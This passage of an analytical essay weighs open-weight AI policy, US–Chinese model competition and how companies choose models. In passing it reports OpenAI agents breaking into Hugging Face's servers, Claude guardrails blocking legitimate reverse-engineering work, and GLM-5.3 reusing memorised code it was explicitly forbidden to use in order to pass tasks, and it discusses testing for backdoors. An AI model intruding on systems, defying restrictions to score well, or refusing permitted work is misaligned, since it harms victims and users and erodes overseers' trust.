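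The marginal benefits of open weights also matter. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Hugging Face needed such models after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. The guardrails on Claude models misclassified its reverse-engineering work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models to investigate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed another argument for openness, that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely".

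A weakness of the marginal-risk argument is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose each new open-weight model completes two more steps of a 32-step attack than the one before. After sixteen releases, anyone can download a model that completes the attack, even though each release added only two steps. A regulator could avoid this by measuring every release against the tools available on a fixed date.

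Marginal risk is also hard to measure because it requires comparing people who have the model with people who have only the existing tools. Benchmarks test a model by itself, and neither government body's lag figures come from an experiment that makes this comparison.

Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that a ban would be impossible to enforce and that governments should prepare for powerful models without guardrails. It judged in July, before GLM-5.3 was released, that Chinese open-weight models did not yet seem able to do much damage. The case for preparing does not depend on that judgement, but it makes it more important to estimate accurately how much time governments have.

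### American dominance or Chinese competition

Commerce Secretary Lutnick read CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as proof that American AI dominates. The two House committees, however, found in their report of 20 November 2026 that American companies were turning to Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, customisable and close to the frontier in performance. They also found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price and performance.

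The report's foreword also claims that China's models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. It cites two evaluations of GLM-5.3. The first, by an unnamed American developer, compared the model's ability to build exploits with Mythos Preview's. The description matches Anthropic's study, in which GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos. The second, by NIST, found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but this ranking does not measure its distance from the American frontier.

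This evidence supports a warning about exploits, but it is too narrow to show that the overall American lead is gone. In Irregular's attack scenarios, GLM-5.3 was still far behind GPT-6 Astra. The word "safely" is also questionable, since a six-month gap would not have been safe if the older frontier models were already dangerous.

The Select Committee had already played down the American lead in its 2025 report on DeepSeek, which put it closer to three months than to the often-cited 18, according to HS Today's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. A year later, CAISI estimated the lead at eight months. The figures are not directly comparable, but they vary enough that a politician can easily find one to support either confidence or alarm.

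Lutnick and the committees were also partly answering different questions. CAISI's comparison of the best American and Chinese models can show who leads in capability. Assessing the committees' concern about a missing alternative requires comparing American and Chinese open-weight models at similar prices. In Raschka's December timeline, the best American open-weight model was about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. This supports the committees on capability, but the timeline does not compare prices.

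A capability score does not measure dependence on a country's models, which comes from how widely they are used. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which then attracts more users. By March 2026, people had published on Hugging Face more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A country can therefore trail in capability for years while its models become the usual starting point for other people's products.

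The House committees also cite data from the routing service OpenRouter. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American token requests on the service in August. The committees warn that this figure could greatly understate the use of these models, because OpenRouter's data exclude models that companies run themselves. The figure could also overstate their market share, since many customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

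A high share of tokens is better evidence of how widely companies use Chinese models than of how much revenue American developers have lost. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At that price difference, Chinese models with 60% of the tokens would account for only about 5% of the spending.

The committees want a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared evaluation infrastructure and lawful access to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. They would also ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they would remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure as well.

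The government could judge the progress of an American open-weight programme by the gap between its models and Chinese open-weight models. A ban on Chinese models needs different evidence, because a hidden backdoor would be dangerous however capable the model is. The relevant tests check whether a model can be hijacked, whether it has hidden behaviour, and whether its developer can influence it after release. Uren finds the committees vague on this point. They warn that ordinary evaluations may miss security problems in Chinese models, which he thinks is probably true of any AI system.

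### Which model to buy

The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies said they considered performance, cost, speed and flexibility when choosing models. They did not choose by national ranking. Airbnb has used Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built a coding model on Kimi K2.5.

An eight-month lag may not matter to a company that wants a model to answer customers' questions, if a model from last year already answers nearly all of them correctly. The lag matters more to a company that wants to convert old programs into another programming language, a task on which V4 Pro did badly. An average over five domains is a poor guide for either company, because neither needs a model for all five.

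The cost of failure can matter more than the lag. Suppose a company receives 1,000 support requests. A closed model would resolve 950 of them and cost 30 cents per request, while an open-weight model would resolve 920 and cost 3 cents per request. Staff would handle the requests the model didn't resolve.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the model | $300 | $30 |
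| Requests left for staff | 50 | 80 |
| Total if staff time costs $5 per request | $550 | $430 |
| Total if staff time costs $20 per request | $1,300 | $1,630 |

The open-weight model is the better buy as long as each failure costs less than $9. The company can't determine from any public benchmark whether it is below that threshold, so it has to test both models on a fairly large sample of its own requests. With 200 requests, a success rate of 95% has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is as large as the difference between these two models.

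The buyer should also measure the cost of each completed task. Semafor found K3 much less efficient than it looked on paper because it used so many tokens. The House committees' price comparison leaves out the cost of hosting a model privately.

Reliability needs to be tested separately from capability. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code after Irregular had explicitly forbidden it, and used that code to reach correct answers. A benchmark that marks only the answer would count those runs as successes. Irregular advises companies to check how well a model follows restrictions before giving it more access. DoorDash treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and uses cryptographic hashes to check whether anyone has altered the model files, although a hash can't show that the original model is safe.

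A buyer also has to consider whether access to a model will last. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, but may not get the next version on the same terms. The House committees note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

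Political concerns can outweigh a model's performance. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, so Cursor has a ready alternative. A company without one would have to weigh the cost of switching against the geopolitical risk, which capability tests don't measure.
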